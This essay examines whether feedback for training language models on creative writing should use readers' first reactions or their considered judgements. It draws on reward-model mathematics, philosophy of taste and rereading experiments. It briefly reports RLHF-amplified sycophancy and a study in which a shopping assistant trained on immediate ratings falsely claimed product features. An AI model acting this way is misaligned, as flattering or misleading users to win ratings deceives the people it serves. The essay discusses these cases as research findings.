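# First reactions and considered judgements as the target of feedback on creative writing

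## Two judgements of one text, and how a rating becomes a reward

Companies that build language models pay people to rate stories, poems and chatbot replies, and then train the models to write texts that would earn higher ratings. A rating records what one person thought at one moment, usually right after reading, and that person may think otherwise later. Suppose a reader finishes a poem and gives it 6 out of 7. The next evening she rereads it slowly, notices that the last stanza only restates the first, and gives it 4. A company that wants its model to write good poems has to decide which of the two ratings to train it on.

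A "first reaction" here is the rating a reader gives immediately after one reading, without being asked to reflect. A "considered endorsement" is the judgement the same reader reaches after rereading or reflecting, and then stands by. The 6 is a first reaction. The 4 is a considered endorsement only if it lasts. If she gave another 6 on a third evening and a 5 on a fourth, her ratings would reflect her moods rather than a settled view. Neither term implies that the judgement is correct, since people can also talk themselves out of liking a good poem.

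Whether a judgement lasts also matters because stability over time is one mark of a genuine preference, according to Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. Other marks they list are giving the same answer to equivalent questions, predicting what the person actually chooses, and fitting her related attitudes. They say people often construct a preference on the spot, from whatever is salient when someone asks. When that happens, reflection constructs another preference, perhaps a better one, since none existed before the question for it to uncover.

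### Four routes from one judgement to the other

The day between the reader's two ratings may have had little to do with the change. She also reread the poem, may have looked for reasons, and might have learned something about it in between.

When she rereads the text, she already knows the ending, so she can see how the opening prepares for it and catch what she skimmed. Researchers on literary reading sometimes have participants reread a text before rating it. In *Affinity for Poetry and Aesthetic Appreciation of Joyful and Sad Poems*, 128 native speakers of German read every poem twice before they rated its beauty and how much they liked it. The study used two readings because earlier experiments, including one with a story by Jorge Luis Borges, suggested that rereading supports a greater "depth of appreciation", measured as the rating after a second reading minus the rating after the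 first. The poetry study took no rating after the first reading, so it cannot show how much anyone's rating changed.

Annotators also do some rereading during ordinary labelling work. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) had 300 people pick the more helpful of two chatbot replies in ten pairs each. They blurred the prompt and replies except under the mouse cursor, so they could track what each person read. In 54% of trials, the annotator left some part of the material and returned to it for at least a second, so the labels in such a dataset are not all pure first reactions. But annotators returned to the reply they eventually chose more often than to the one they rejected (38.4% of cases against 25.4%), and 74% of those who reread anything looked last at the reply they chose. This looks more like a last check on a decision than a fresh reading.

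Giving reasons is a different exercise because it favours whatever the reader can put into words. She can name a rhyme scheme more easily than the effect of a pause. Interviewers in *Label from Somewhere* (2026) asked annotators whether they would have liked to adjust their ranking of a text after analysing it in more detail. Experimenters have trouble separating the effect of such analysis from the effect of seeing the work again. In *When Challenging Art Gets Liked*, participants rated ten portraits, judged each on twenty further scales, and then rated them again. They had both thought hard about each portrait and returned to it twenty times, so either could explain a change in liking.

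Judgements can change over time without any deliberate thought. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that remember personal details about their users, ten people judged the same pairs of replies again after three days, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same reply in 51 of 75 comparisons. They kept their preference in 34 of the 46 cases where they had first called one reply much better, but in only 17 of the 29 where they had called it slightly better, which is not far from half. The sample is small, and the count does not separate a reversal from a move to "about the same". The researchers kept only the "much better" judgements for their model. This is a sensible way to get clean data, but it discards the close calls, where a second judgement is most likely to change the label.

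Taste in pictures also drifts. Pugach, Leder and Graham (2017), in *How Stable Are Human Aesthetic Preferences Across the Lifespan?*, had 76 people aged 3 to 99 rank sets of eight pictures from least to most favourite, and rank them again two weeks later. Undergraduates were the most stable group, but even they moved each picture by about one place on average, compared with about 2.6 places for random ranking. Nobody in either study had to think harder between the two sessions, so this drift is a baseline. A change after reflection is evidence of an effect of reflection only if it is larger than the drift or more consistently in one direction.

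Learning a new fact about a text changes what the reader is judging. She may discover that the poet copied the best line, or that a program wrote the whole thing. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, which reports 16 preregistered experiments with 27,491 participants, found that people rated creative writing lower when they believed that an AI model had written it or helped to write it. *Know Your Author* (2026), a smaller experiment on short fiction, found no reliable effect of AI labels. Both studies compared different groups of readers, so neither observed anyone changing her mind. With a chatbot, the new fact is often how its advice turned out. Hindsight feedback is a rating that someone gives after seeing that outcome or a simulation of it. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a shopping assistant on immediate ratings from a language model playing the customer.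 Satisfaction rose during training while the benefit to the simulated customers fell, because the assistant began to claim features that the products lacked.

These routes can lead the same reader to different ratings. On a second reading, she may raise the poem to 7 because she catches a pun. If she then has to defend the 7, she may lower it to 5 because she cannot say what the pun is for. Later, she may hear the same pun in an old song and settle on 3. Considered endorsement, as defined above, covers rereading and reasoning; the passing of time mainly tests whether the result holds. Anyone who claims that readers "change their minds on reflection" has to say whether the readers reread the text, reasoned about it or let time pass.

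### From preference labels to a reward model

Training on such judgements is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps. First, developers train a language model until it can follow a user's request. Second, they collect human judgements to train a reward model. Typically, they show a rater two texts written for the same prompt and record which one she prefers as a preference label. The reward model learns from these labels to take in a prompt and a text and output a single number estimating how well the text would do with raters. Third, the language model writes new texts, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the language model to make high-scoring texts more likely. The reward model replaces the rater in this step, and it can only reproduce the kind of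 judgement that the labels contained.

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, an older statistical model of paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

P(A preferred to B) is the probability that a rater picks text A over text B. The scores of the two texts are rA and rB, and exp(z) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power z. The probability is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when A's score is higher by 1, 88% when it is higher by 2, and 27% when it is lower by 1.

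Training starts from more or less arbitrary scores and corrects them label by label. The penalty for each label is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. Suppose the reward model scores A 1 point higher than B. If the rater chose A, the penalty is 0.31 and the scores barely move. If she chose B, the penalty is 1.31, and the correction raises B's score and lowers A's. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences and warns against reading the raw score as an absolute measure of worth.

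The usual interpretation of these labels assumes, as *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) spells out, that for any two texts, A and B, there is one stable probability that people prefer A, and that disagreement among raters is noise around it. If first reactions and considered endorsements differ systematically, there are two such probabilities. A typical dataset can't be used to distinguish them, because it records the prompt, the two texts, the choice and often a timestamp, but not what the rater had just been reading or how long she had been working.

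### Which changes of mind reach the model

Let reflection change the score of text A by dA and the score of text B by dB. The gap after reflection is then

(rA + dA) − (rB + dB) = (rA − rB) + (dA − dB).

If dA equals dB, the last bracket is zero and the gap is unchanged. A reader who adds half a point to every poem on a second reading gives the same preference labels as before, so the developer gets the same reward model. The labels also stay the same if the shift differs between prompts, because raters compare texts that answer the same prompt. Rereading could raise every sonnet's score by two points and leave every limerick's unchanged, and a developer who compares sonnets only with sonnets would see no difference.

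A finding that ratings rise on rereading bears on the choice of target only if the rise is larger for some texts than for others, because a uniform rise does not show that training on slower ratings would produce a different model.

Suppose A leads B by 1 on first reaction and by only 0.2 after reflection. The formula predicts that 73 raters in 100 choose A the first time and 55 the second time, so at least 18 people have changed their label, though A still wins. Suppose instead that A trails by 1 after reflection. Then only 27 choose A, and the reward model learns to favour B. A preference flip occurs when people prefer one text on first reaction and the other on considered endorsement. For a single rater, a flip is the only change an ordinary label can show, because the label records which text won but not the margin.

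Sun (2024) argues in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a reward model need only rank texts correctly, so the margins between scores matter very little if the order stays the same. This is plainly true when a developer uses the scores to pick the best text from a batch, but less true when the optimiser uses the scores themselves, because a wider gap then changes the generator more.

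Random flips in both directions shrink a majority but usually don't reverse it. If 73 of 100 raters choose A and a random quarter of each camp then switches sides, about 62 choose A. Flips that favour one kind of text can reverse the majority, and there is some evidence that unstable judgements do lean in one direction. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent annotators from a dataset on harmful content, the majority verdict reversed for 18.6% of prompts. This finding may not apply to judgements of poems.

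Absolute ratings, such as a thumbs-up or a number of stars, lack the protection that comparison gives. A developer can fit each 0 or 1 to the score of a single text, in the way Lambert describes for models that learn whether an answer is correct:

P(thumbs-up for A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−rA))

A thumbs-up rates one text alone, so a shift in scores cannot cancel out as it can when two texts are compared. If rereading adds 0.5 to a text that scored 0, the predicted share of thumbs-up rises from 50% to 62%. This would be harmless if every rater reread and every text rose equally, because the order of the texts would stay the same, but in practice the conditions vary. If raters reread the short poems but, pressed for time, read the long ones only once, the reward model will add half a point to short poems. Even an equal rise matters if a developer uses a fixed cut-off, such as keeping only texts with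 mostly thumbs-up, because a different set of texts will pass.

A thumbs-up also means different things to different people, as *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) points out, and it separates close candidates poorly. Comparisons do this better, but they amplify subtle and often unimportant differences of tone or style, according to *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), which tested language models as judges. If human raters behave the same way, placing two poems side by side protects the training from uniform shifts but gives extra weight to surface features, which may well be what a first reaction picks up.

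### How optimisation enlarges a small gap

Optimisation can turn a reward lead of 0.2, which means that raters split 55 to 45, into a much larger difference in what the generator writes. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses this effect for sycophancy, the tendency of a chatbot to agree with a user's mistaken belief, but its theorem covers any feature of a text. The analysis starts from the standard training objective, which is to maximise reward minus a penalty for departing from the generator's original behaviour. The ideal solution multiplies the original probability of each text by exp(β × r) and rescales the results so that they sum to one, where r is the text's reward and β is the strength of optimisation. The larger β is, the weaker the penalty.

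Take an invented case. A model ends half of its poems with a tidy moral and leaves the other half open. On first reaction readers like the tidy poems slightly better, by 0.2. After a day they like the open ones better by the same 0.2. The poems are otherwise equally good. Training on first reactions multiplies the odds of a tidy ending by exp(0.2β):

| Strength of optimisation (β) | Tidy endings after training on first reactions | Tidy endings after training on considered endorsements |
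|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 55% | 45% |
| 5 | 73% | 27% |
| 10 | 88% | 12% |
| 20 | 98% | 2% |

The readers are close to evenly divided at every stage, but at high β the two models write almost entirely different poems. The figures stay the same if the poems also differ in other ways, as long as good and bad poems are equally common with both endings.

A developer can get a similar result without retraining the generator by drawing several drafts and keeping the one with the highest score. If the drafts differ only in their endings, the best of eight will have a tidy ending whenever at least one of them does, which happens more than 99% of the time. Other differences between drafts would weaken this effect, because an excellent poem with an open ending could outscore a dull one with a tidy ending.

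Shapira and colleagues found in their experiments that such reward gaps were common and that behaviour drifted in every configuration they considered. They also cite public accounts that attribute lapses in deployed models to overweighted short-term feedback. The best-known case is OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025. How far a model drifts depends on where it starts. A generator that writes tidy endings 1% of the time reaches only 2.7% at a β of 5, but 36% at a β of 20.

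## Philosophical arguments over which judgement should count

If a reward lead of 0.2 can determine how nearly every poem ends, a developer needs a reason to choose between first reactions and considered judgements. Philosophers writing on taste have argued about whose liking shows that a work is good, and those writing on well-being have argued about whether a person's good lies in what she wants now or in what she would want if she knew more. Both groups lean towards the better-informed judgement, but hardly any of these philosophers had paid raters in mind, so their arguments need an extra step before they apply to a reader rating a poem.

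### Hume's true judges

In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), the Scottish philosopher David Hume argues that nobody treats all tastes as equally right when two writers differ greatly in quality. Someone who ranked John Ogilby, a minor poet, level with Milton would sound as absurd as someone who called a molehill as high as Tenerife. Hume is answering the view that nobody's taste can be wrong because a feeling refers to nothing beyond itself. On that view, a thousand people could feel a thousand different things about a poem and all be right.

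Hume uses a story from *Don Quixote* to explain how one person's taste can be better than another's. Two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste a cask of wine. One detects leather and the other iron, and people laugh at both until someone empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong. Hume thinks some people similarly detect qualities in a poem that others miss. In his view, these qualities naturally produce the feeling of beauty, though beauty is not in the poem the way the key was in the cask.

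Practice improves this ability, and Hume counts rereading as practice. He says that on a first reading "a flutter or hurry of thought" hides how the parts of a work relate. He adds that florid, superficial beauty pleases at first but soon palls. The second remark matters more for preference labels, because writing that pleases early and palls later would change which piece readers prefer, whereas haste that blurred every poem equally would not.

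Hume's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Some qualities of a work tend to please people whose faculties are in good order.
2. On a first reading, haste hides some of these qualities, and superficial ones please more than they will later.
3. People with delicate perception, practice, wide comparison, good sense and no prejudice detect the qualities more reliably.
4. So the joint verdict of such people, whom Hume calls true judges, is the standard of taste.

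Hume's argument proves more than a defender of considered endorsement needs. True judges are rare, but considered endorsement comes from ordinary raters, who can reread a poem within a day but cannot quickly acquire decades of reading. A preference label records one comparison, whereas Hume expected a judge to know the admired works of many ages. A developer who accepts the whole argument should replace most raters with critics, while one who accepts only the second premise has a reason to let the existing raters read twice. Hume gives some support for a second reading, since he thinks many people with a faint sense of beauty can still relish a fine stroke once someone points it out.

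Hume also accepts that some differences in taste will remain however carefully people judge. A reader's favourite may be Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and she need not have been wrong at any age. Two raters who still disagree after rereading may therefore both be right, and averaging their scores would misrepresent both judgements.

### What an informed reader would want

The argument from well-being starts from the good of the reader rather than the merit of the poem. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes someone who has no wish to eat pineapple but would love it if he tried it. His lack of desire does not show that he would get nothing from eating it. Noggle, in *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, describes Dave, an unhappy loner whose life a cat would improve, although he has never thought of getting one. Such cases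 persuade many philosophers that what is good for a person depends on what she would want if she were better informed.

Philosophers disagree about how well informed a person must be for her judgement to count. Richard Brandt, whose definition of "good" Velleman (1988) examines, treated a desire as rational if it survives when the person repeatedly and vividly pictures the relevant facts. Murphy (1999) points out that Brandt requires only knowledge of established facts, while Peter Railton requires full information. In *Dispositional theories of value*, first published in 1989, David Lewis (2009) defines a value as whatever we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions, then asks which conditions are ideal and who "we" are. According to Sobel, Lewis wants the judge to imagine the options accurately but does not require her to know every fact.

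*Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) quotes a 1986 passage in which Railton gives his version. He imagines an ordinary person, A, who gains complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his circumstances and so becomes A+. Railton asks what A+ would want A to want if A+ were in A's actual position, rather than what A+ wants for himself. The distinction matters for reading because becoming fully informed can destroy the need in question. For example, A+ already knows how every detective novel ends and has no use for one on a train journey, but he may still be glad for A to have one.

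Applied to ratings, the shared argument is this:

1. What is good for a reader depends on what she herself would want or like.
2. If she likes a text because she has misread or half-read it, she likes the text as she imagines it to be.
3. Rereading and reflection give her a more accurate view of the text.
4. So her considered judgement is a better guide to her good than her first reaction.

The third premise is an empirical claim, and it may be false when reflection consists of looking for reasons that sound good. David Enoch raises a more philosophical objection to the second, which Sobel sets out. People check the battery in a watch because the time does not depend on the watch. If the position of the hands determined the time, there would be nothing to check. Similarly, if a reader's liking makes a poem good for her, it is unclear why anyone should correct her liking first. Enoch concludes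 that people who insist on informed desires are covertly treating desire as an instrument for detecting some independent value.

Sobel replies to Enoch with the example of an ice cream taste test. A careful tester has people cleanse their palates, makes sure they are equally hungry and varies the order of the flavours. She wants each person to respond to the ice cream rather than to the toothpaste he used that morning, even though she does not believe that one flavour is best regardless of anyone's taste. This seems right, and it answers Enoch on the narrow question of whether someone who grounds value in desire has any reason to prefer informed desires.

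The ice-cream test supports slow ratings less than it seems to, because the taster doesn't take a second spoonful the next day or have to defend his choice. An alert, unhurried rater who reads poems in random order already meets most of the test's conditions on a first reading. A second reading helps only when one careful reading can't take in everything in the text, as with some poems but very few jokes.

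### Objections to the idealised reader

Rosati (1995) calls the theories of Brandt, Railton and their predecessors "Ideal Advisor" accounts. One of her objections, according to Norlin's (1995) review, is that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. An advisor who has absorbed every fact and imagined every life may care about quite different things. For example, an idealised version of a reader, who had read all the poetry ever written, might find the actual reader's favourite poem trite, and the actual reader could fairly ask why that judgement should matter to her.

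Sobel answers that people rarely feel alienated by the thought that they would like something if they knew it better. They ask locals which restaurants are good, and they take "try it, you might like it" as a friendly suggestion. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies to Rosati that a person's ideals about who to become are already among her motives, so she may welcome the changes that information brings. Both replies work better for small changes than for large ones. Murphy suggests that a theory that required less information might escape the criticism altogether, and considered endorsement requires very little, since the judge is the same reader a day or a week later.

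This modesty does not help with another difficulty, which Sobel raised in an earlier paper (1994). No one can have every experience, because having some of them rules out others. Someone who has already had many kisses cannot find out what a first kiss would have been like for a person who had never kissed anyone. Sobel counts Velleman, Rosati and Loeb (1995) among those who also doubted that anyone could have an accurate impression of every option at once. Readers face this problem with a single book, because the first reading removes the surprise from the second.

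*Against utilitarianism*, an online summary of Sobel's 1994 paper, distinguishes two ways an ideal judge might sample different lives. A "serial" judge lives them one after another, so each influences the next, while an "amnesia" judge forgets each life before starting another. Someone who rereads a book is normally a serial judge. A company could wait until she had forgotten the book before asking her to reread it, but it would then collect another first reaction.

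Reflection also has no obvious stopping point. Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* lists improvements a theorist might make to the judge, including more intelligence, willpower, empathy, dispassion and consistency. These improvements might not all lead to the same verdict. The reader who lowered her score for the poem from 7 to 5 to 3 had thought a little more each time, and more thought might have raised it to 6.

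One reply is to stop when another round of reflection no longer changes which of two texts the reader prefers. This rule is workable, although she might also stop changing her mind because she is tired of the poems. A commenter on *Against utilitarianism* has a better suggestion for the cases this rule doesn't settle, which is that two lives may be incomparable if some well-informed versions of a person recommend one and others recommend the other. Similarly, a developer could record a tie between two poems when different lines of reflection lead the same reader to different preferences.

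The worry about prestige is harder to answer. A reader who thinks again about a poem may remember what her teachers admired. Hume's essay shows how easily education can pass for discernment. He says that a bad critic who is shown an established principle of art and how it applies must conclude that the fault lies in himself. He thinks Milton is obviously better than Ogilby, and that Joseph Addison's essays are just as obviously better than the work of John Bunyan, who wrote *The Pilgrim's Progress*. Many later critics have ranked Bunyan higher, so even a judgement Hume considered beyond dispute owed something to the taste of his circle.

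Hume argues that prejudice disqualifies a judge, including anyone who praises a poem because of the name on it. He also argues that time corrects fashion, since a bad poet's popularity fades, while Homer was still admired in Paris and London two thousand years after he was admired in Athens. A developer can act on the first argument by hiding authors' names, but can't wait for time to test a work before labelling it. Hiding names also doesn't remove the effects of schooling, because a literary education gives readers both the practice that Hume values and the habit of admiring what other educated people admire.

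### Kivy's case for reading once

The philosopher Peter Kivy thought that praise for rereading was a kind of snobbery. Barbero and Calzavarini (2026) set out his position and reply to it in *Repeatable Experiences of Music and Texts*. In *The Performance of Reading* (2006), Kivy compares silent reading to a musical performance in the head and asks why people replay a favourite recording but seldom reread a novel. He answers that they read novels mainly for the plot. Once they know how things come out, he says, "the major source of artistic satisfaction has been exhausted". Readers who do return to a novel usually wait until they have forgotten it, so the second reading is much like a first one.

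Vladimir Nabokov held the opposite view. He told his students that one cannot read a book but only reread it. He argued that on a first reading, the effort of moving through the lines and learning what the book is about interferes with appreciating it as art, whereas by the third or fourth, the reader can take it in more as she would a painting. Kivy grants that such reading is rewarding but objects that most novels, including great ones, were written for a different reader, who reads for pleasure, thinks about the book and moves on to another.

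Kivy's subject was the difference between music and literature, and he did not discuss which ratings to collect. An argument for first reactions needs a further step:

1. Readers get much of their pleasure from some texts by finding out what happens, or by being surprised.
2. They can do this only once per text, unless they forget it.
3. Most people read such texts only once, and the writers expect them to.
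4. So the first reading is the one that a rating should measure.

The argument applies even more clearly to jokes than to novels. A reader who rates a joke 6 on Monday and 2 on Friday, after hearing it four more times, has not discovered that her Monday rating was wrong. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* makes the related claim that the value of a life for someone depends on how she feels about it while she is leading it, not on how she would have felt had she never led it. If the same holds for reading, the reader's pleasure while reading counts regardless of any later change of mood.

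Barbero and Calzavarini attack the first two premises. They point out that children beg for stories they already know, and that audiences of ancient Greek theatre and Javanese shadow puppetry came to see familiar plots. Readers also care about how a story is told, even when they already know the ending, and the images they form can differ from one reading to the next. They also cite several experiments that found higher ratings on a second reading, but they do not claim to have conclusively refuted Kivy, since most of the texts were short and the settings artificial.

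Evidence about people's reading habits partly supports each side. *Re-reading in stylistics* surveyed 60 students of English at two British universities. About 93% said they reread books at least sometimes, though none said they always did. Enjoyment or appreciation was the most common reason. These are unusually committed readers who were asked only about books, and they choose which books to reread, presumably ones they liked. The survey is evidence against the idea that only professors reread, but it does not undermine Kivy's third premise for most texts, because few people return to a joke or to a story they asked a chatbot to write for a train journey.

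How much weight a second rating deserves depends on what it measures. Suppose that story A earns 6 on a first reading and 4 on a second, while story B earns 5 and then 7. If 100 people read each story and five of them reread it, A gives them 620 points of enjoyment and B gives 535. B overtakes A only if at least 34 of the 100 reread. This comparison assumes that each rating records how much someone enjoyed one reading. But if A's second rating is lower because the plot makes no sense, the flaw was there for all 100 readers, and the five who reread the story noticed something about the text that the other 95 missed.

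### A thriller, a lyric poem and a condolence message

Suppose a reader finishes a thriller and gives it 6. The next morning she realises that the murderer was in hospital on the night of the murder, and she lowers her rating to 3. Her sister, who also gave it 6, rereads the book a week later and gives it 3 because she already knows who did it. Both ratings fell to 3, but only the first reader thinks her 6 was a mistake. Her sister would still recommend the book to someone who had not read it.

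Kivy's argument supports the sister's 6 more strongly than the first reader's, because Kivy too expects people to think about what they read, and the first reader found the flaw by thinking, without a second reading. A defender of first reactions could answer that she enjoyed the book and would never have noticed the hospital if nobody had asked her to think again. That reply is fair if the book was only meant to fill a journey, but weaker if she paid for a mystery she could have solved, since on Sobel's view she liked a plot that the book did not contain.

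Railton's question suits the thriller better than a plain request for a new rating. A researcher could ask the reader whether, knowing what she knows now, she would want someone in her earlier position to read it. Her answer would be a considered judgement about the first reading. Her memory of that reading is imperfect, and knowing the ending may make the twist seem more obvious than it was, so a rating made on the train would still be a useful check.

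Hume's argument is strongest for lyric poems. A fourteen-line poem takes little time to reread, and it may depend on an echo between the first and last lines that a reader can't hear until she reaches the end. Kivy makes an exception for dense verse such as John Donne's, although he thinks people reread it for study rather than pleasure. Barbero and Calzavarini find it odd that his main argument leaves out poetry, since people return to favourite poems without tiring of them. If a reader lowers her score from 6 to 4 on rereading because the last stanza only repeats the first, a developer learns more about the poem from the 4. The risk that prestige will sway readers is also greatest with poetry, because schools teach people which poems to admire. That is a reason to use the reader's own second reading and to keep her from seeing a critic's verdict first, though neither is necessary for a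 limerick.

The person who rates a text is sometimes not the person who will read it. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a message to a friend whose father has died. The chatbot writes four polished sentences about a long life well lived, and the user, moved, gives them a thumbs-up. An hour later he remembers that the father was 52. Hume argued that a critic from another country or age must put himself in the place of an orator's particular audience before he can judge the speech. The user is in the critic's position, since his first reaction shows how the message strikes someone who is not grieving.

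The grieving friend may read the message once, late at night, among thirty others. Her first reaction matters a great deal because the message is meant to comfort her at that moment, though she may also keep it and read it again in a year. The user therefore has good reason to reflect, but on how she will feel when she opens it rather than on whether the prose improves with study. If he polishes it for an hour to suit his own taste, he could easily make it worse. A company cannot simply collect the friend's rating instead, because it would be unkind to send her a survey while she is in mourning.

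### Whether the target depends on what the text is for

The general principle behind these cases is Hume's view that every work has a purpose and is better the more it suits that purpose. He says the purpose of eloquence is to persuade, of history to instruct, and of poetry to please through the passions and the imagination. If some texts achieve their purpose on a first reading and others only over several, then the reading that counts should vary with the text. A thriller can succeed completely in one sitting, but a history that leaves a reader with a false belief has failed, even if she rated it highly at first.

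A developer would need to know the purpose of each text, which is often clear from the prompt. "Something to read on a flight" and "a poem for my parents' golden wedding" call for different tests. Other prompts are as brief as "write a story", and readers sometimes discover what they want from a story while reading it. A text can also serve more than one purpose, since a good thriller may reward a second reading. And a company that decides the purpose can pick whichever rating suits it, by classing anything that does badly on reflection as light entertainment.

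Persuasive writing is a harder case for the principle. A fundraising letter that makes exaggerated claims may suit its purpose perfectly, and its readers' first reactions will show this because they give money. They may regret giving when they learn how the charity spends the money. How well the letter suits its purpose doesn't settle whether that purpose deserves to succeed, so in this case the developer needs the considered judgement of the people who received the letter as well as the satisfaction of the person who ordered it.

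## Experiments in which readers rate a text, reread it and rate it again

Hume expected readers to tire of showy writing and to enjoy subtler writing more with time, while Kivy expected most novels to lose their main attraction once the reader knew the plot. Psychologists can test such predictions by having people rate a text, reread it and rate it again. Dixon, Bortolussi and colleagues (1993) introduced this method, which they called the rereading paradigm, in *Literary processing and interpretation* because they suspected that the effects of good literature often appear only after the first reading.

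Dixon and colleagues did not trust a single rating to measure those effects, because a reader may rate a story highly just because the subject is pleasant or she shares its outlook. They reasoned that such influences would be about equally strong at both readings, so subtracting the first rating from the second would remove them and leave the depth of appreciation, which they expected to be larger for literature than for other stories. However, subtraction also removes information about how much readers like the text overall, which a developer needs because the text that gains the most on rereading can still be the one readers like least.

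### A Borges story and a magazine crime story

The 45 readers in the first experiment were psychology undergraduates at the University of Alberta. None had taken more than one university course in English or literature, and hardly any named a classic among their favourite books. About half read "Emma Zunz", by Jorge Luis Borges, in which a young woman who blames her employer for her father's ruin and death kills him and arranges the evidence so that she can claim self-defence. The others read "Death was her Dowry", a murder story from a true-detective magazine, which the researchers had corrected and edited to a similar length.

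After reading, the students answered 15 questions, three of which asked for an overall verdict on a seven-point scale. They then read the same story again and answered again. The average answers to the three questions were as follows:

| Question | "Emma Zunz", first reading | "Emma Zunz", second reading | "Death was her Dowry", first reading | "Death was her Dowry", second reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
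| Is it good literature? | 3.91 | 4.82 | 3.87 | 4.13 |
| Did you enjoy it? | 3.77 | 4.41 | 4.65 | 4.65 |
| Would you recommend it? | 3.18 | 4.18 | 3.74 | 4.09 |
| Sum | 10.86 | 13.41 | 12.26 | 12.87 |

The crime story led by 1.40 points after one reading, and the Borges story led by 0.54 points after two. The group as a whole reversed its preference, so training a model on the first ratings would push it in the opposite direction from training it on the second.

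The order changed because "Emma Zunz" had trailed the crime story by 1.40 points and then gained 1.94 points more than it did. Dixon and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 0.31 to 3.56 for that difference in gains. The interval excludes zero, so the gap between the stories probably did narrow. But a reversal requires a difference of more than 1.40, and the interval includes smaller values. If the true difference were 0.31, the crime story would still lead by 1.09 after the second reading. The initial lead of 1.40 is also uncertain, because it comes from two different groups of 22 or 23 people, and the researchers report no interval for the lead at either reading. Since nobody read both stories, the experiment can't show that any reader's preference changed.

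The flip also depends on adding the scores for the three questions together. On enjoyment, the crime story stayed ahead, although its lead shrank from 0.88 to 0.24. On literary merit, the two stories began almost level and Borges pulled ahead. The question about recommending the story was the only one on which a clear initial lead reversed, from 0.56 in favour of the crime story to 0.09 in favour of Borges. If these averages are right, a developer who asked raters "Which did you enjoy more?" would have seen them favour the crime story both times, so the wording of the question may matter as much as its timing.

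Kivy's prediction fared badly here. Enjoyment of the crime story was 4.65 both before and after its readers knew how it ended.

### Removing the narrator's doubts

Dixon and colleagues then tried to find out what readers of "Emma Zunz" had gained from the second reading. They suspected that the gain had to do with the narrator, who keeps saying "perhaps" and wonders what Emma was thinking. They interpreted his doubts as a warning, because Emma concludes from a letter and a memory that her employer is guilty, everyone who hears her account of the killing believes it, and the reader is tempted to trust the story on similarly thin evidence.

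To test this, the researchers rewrote 17 passages, about 5% of the words, so that the narrator no longer sounded unsure. For instance, "Perhaps it comforted her" became "It comforted her". They also added similar expressions of doubt to the crime story. Two new groups of 24 psychology students read and reread the altered stories, and the researchers compared them with the students from the first experiment.

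The result depended on how much people read for pleasure. Among those who read more than three hours a week, the original "Emma Zunz" gained 2.78 points more on rereading than the version without doubts, with an interval of 0.47 to 5.09. Among those who read less, it gained 0.36 points less, with an interval of −2.52 to 1.79. The infrequent readers still gained more from Borges than from the crime story, but apparently for some reason other than the doubts. The frequent readers averaged only 5.5 hours a week, so noticing the doubts does not seem to require a literary education. The evidence that the two groups differ is fragile, because the interval for the difference runs from 0.10 to 6.19 and barely excludes zero.

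The average ratings tell a slightly different story from the gains. Summing the three questions as before gives these totals:

| Version | First reading | Second reading | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Emma Zunz" with doubts (original) | 10.86 | 13.41 | 2.55 |
| "Emma Zunz" without doubts | 12.00 | 13.25 | 1.25 |
| "Death was her Dowry" without doubts (original) | 12.26 | 12.87 | 0.61 |
| "Death was her Dowry" with doubts | 9.79 | 9.83 | 0.04 |

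After the second reading, the two versions of "Emma Zunz" had almost equal ratings. The original's rating rose more, mainly because it started lower. On these figures, the narrator's doubts lowered the story's rating by more than a point at the first reading and raised it very little at the second. A developer who used the first ratings would therefore teach a model to cut the doubts, while the second ratings would give no strong reason to cut or keep them. The frequent readers may have ended up clearly preferring the original, but the researchers report only the gains for that group, not the ratings.

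In the crime story, the doubts seem to have lowered the total at both readings, by about 2.5 points the first time and 3 points the second. Dixon and colleagues say that adding the doubts had almost no effect on depth of appreciation. That is a fair description of the gains, but the lower totals show that the gain is a poor guide to which version people would rather read.

All these comparisons between versions are between new students and those from the earlier experiment. Because students were not randomly assigned to a version, some of the differences may be due to differences between the two groups.

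### The Dutch replications

Kuijpers and Hakemulder (2017), in *Understanding and Appreciating Literary Texts Through Rereading*, repeated the test of the narrator's doubts and added two experiments with other texts. They wanted to know whether, on a second reading, readers come to appreciate an author's technique or only follow the story better. In all three experiments, participants read a story in Dutch, either as a normal translation or in a version with plainer writing. They rated seven statements about their appreciation, such as whether the story was beautiful, exciting or well written, and five about how well they thought they had understood it.

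In the first experiment, 97 students of languages and literature at Utrecht University read "Emma Zunz". Kuijpers and Hakemulder compared the original with a plainer version in which they had changed the same 17 passages. Some students reread the story at once, and others did so a week later. Overall, appreciation did not rise significantly, and neither the version nor the delay made a significant difference. Among students who reread immediately, ratings rose more for the plainer version (from 3.76 to 4.17) than for the original (from 3.79 to 3.98). Among those who reread after a week, ratings of both versions fell slightly.

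Reading experience also had a different effect than it had in Canada. Kuijpers and Hakemulder measured it by how many real authors people could pick out of a list that included invented names, since people may exaggerate the hours they spend reading. The less experienced students gained more from rereading, and they gained more from the plainer version. The Dutch students differed from the Canadian ones in several ways, including their choice of degree, so the failure to replicate does not show that the first result was a fluke, but the result may not hold for other readers.

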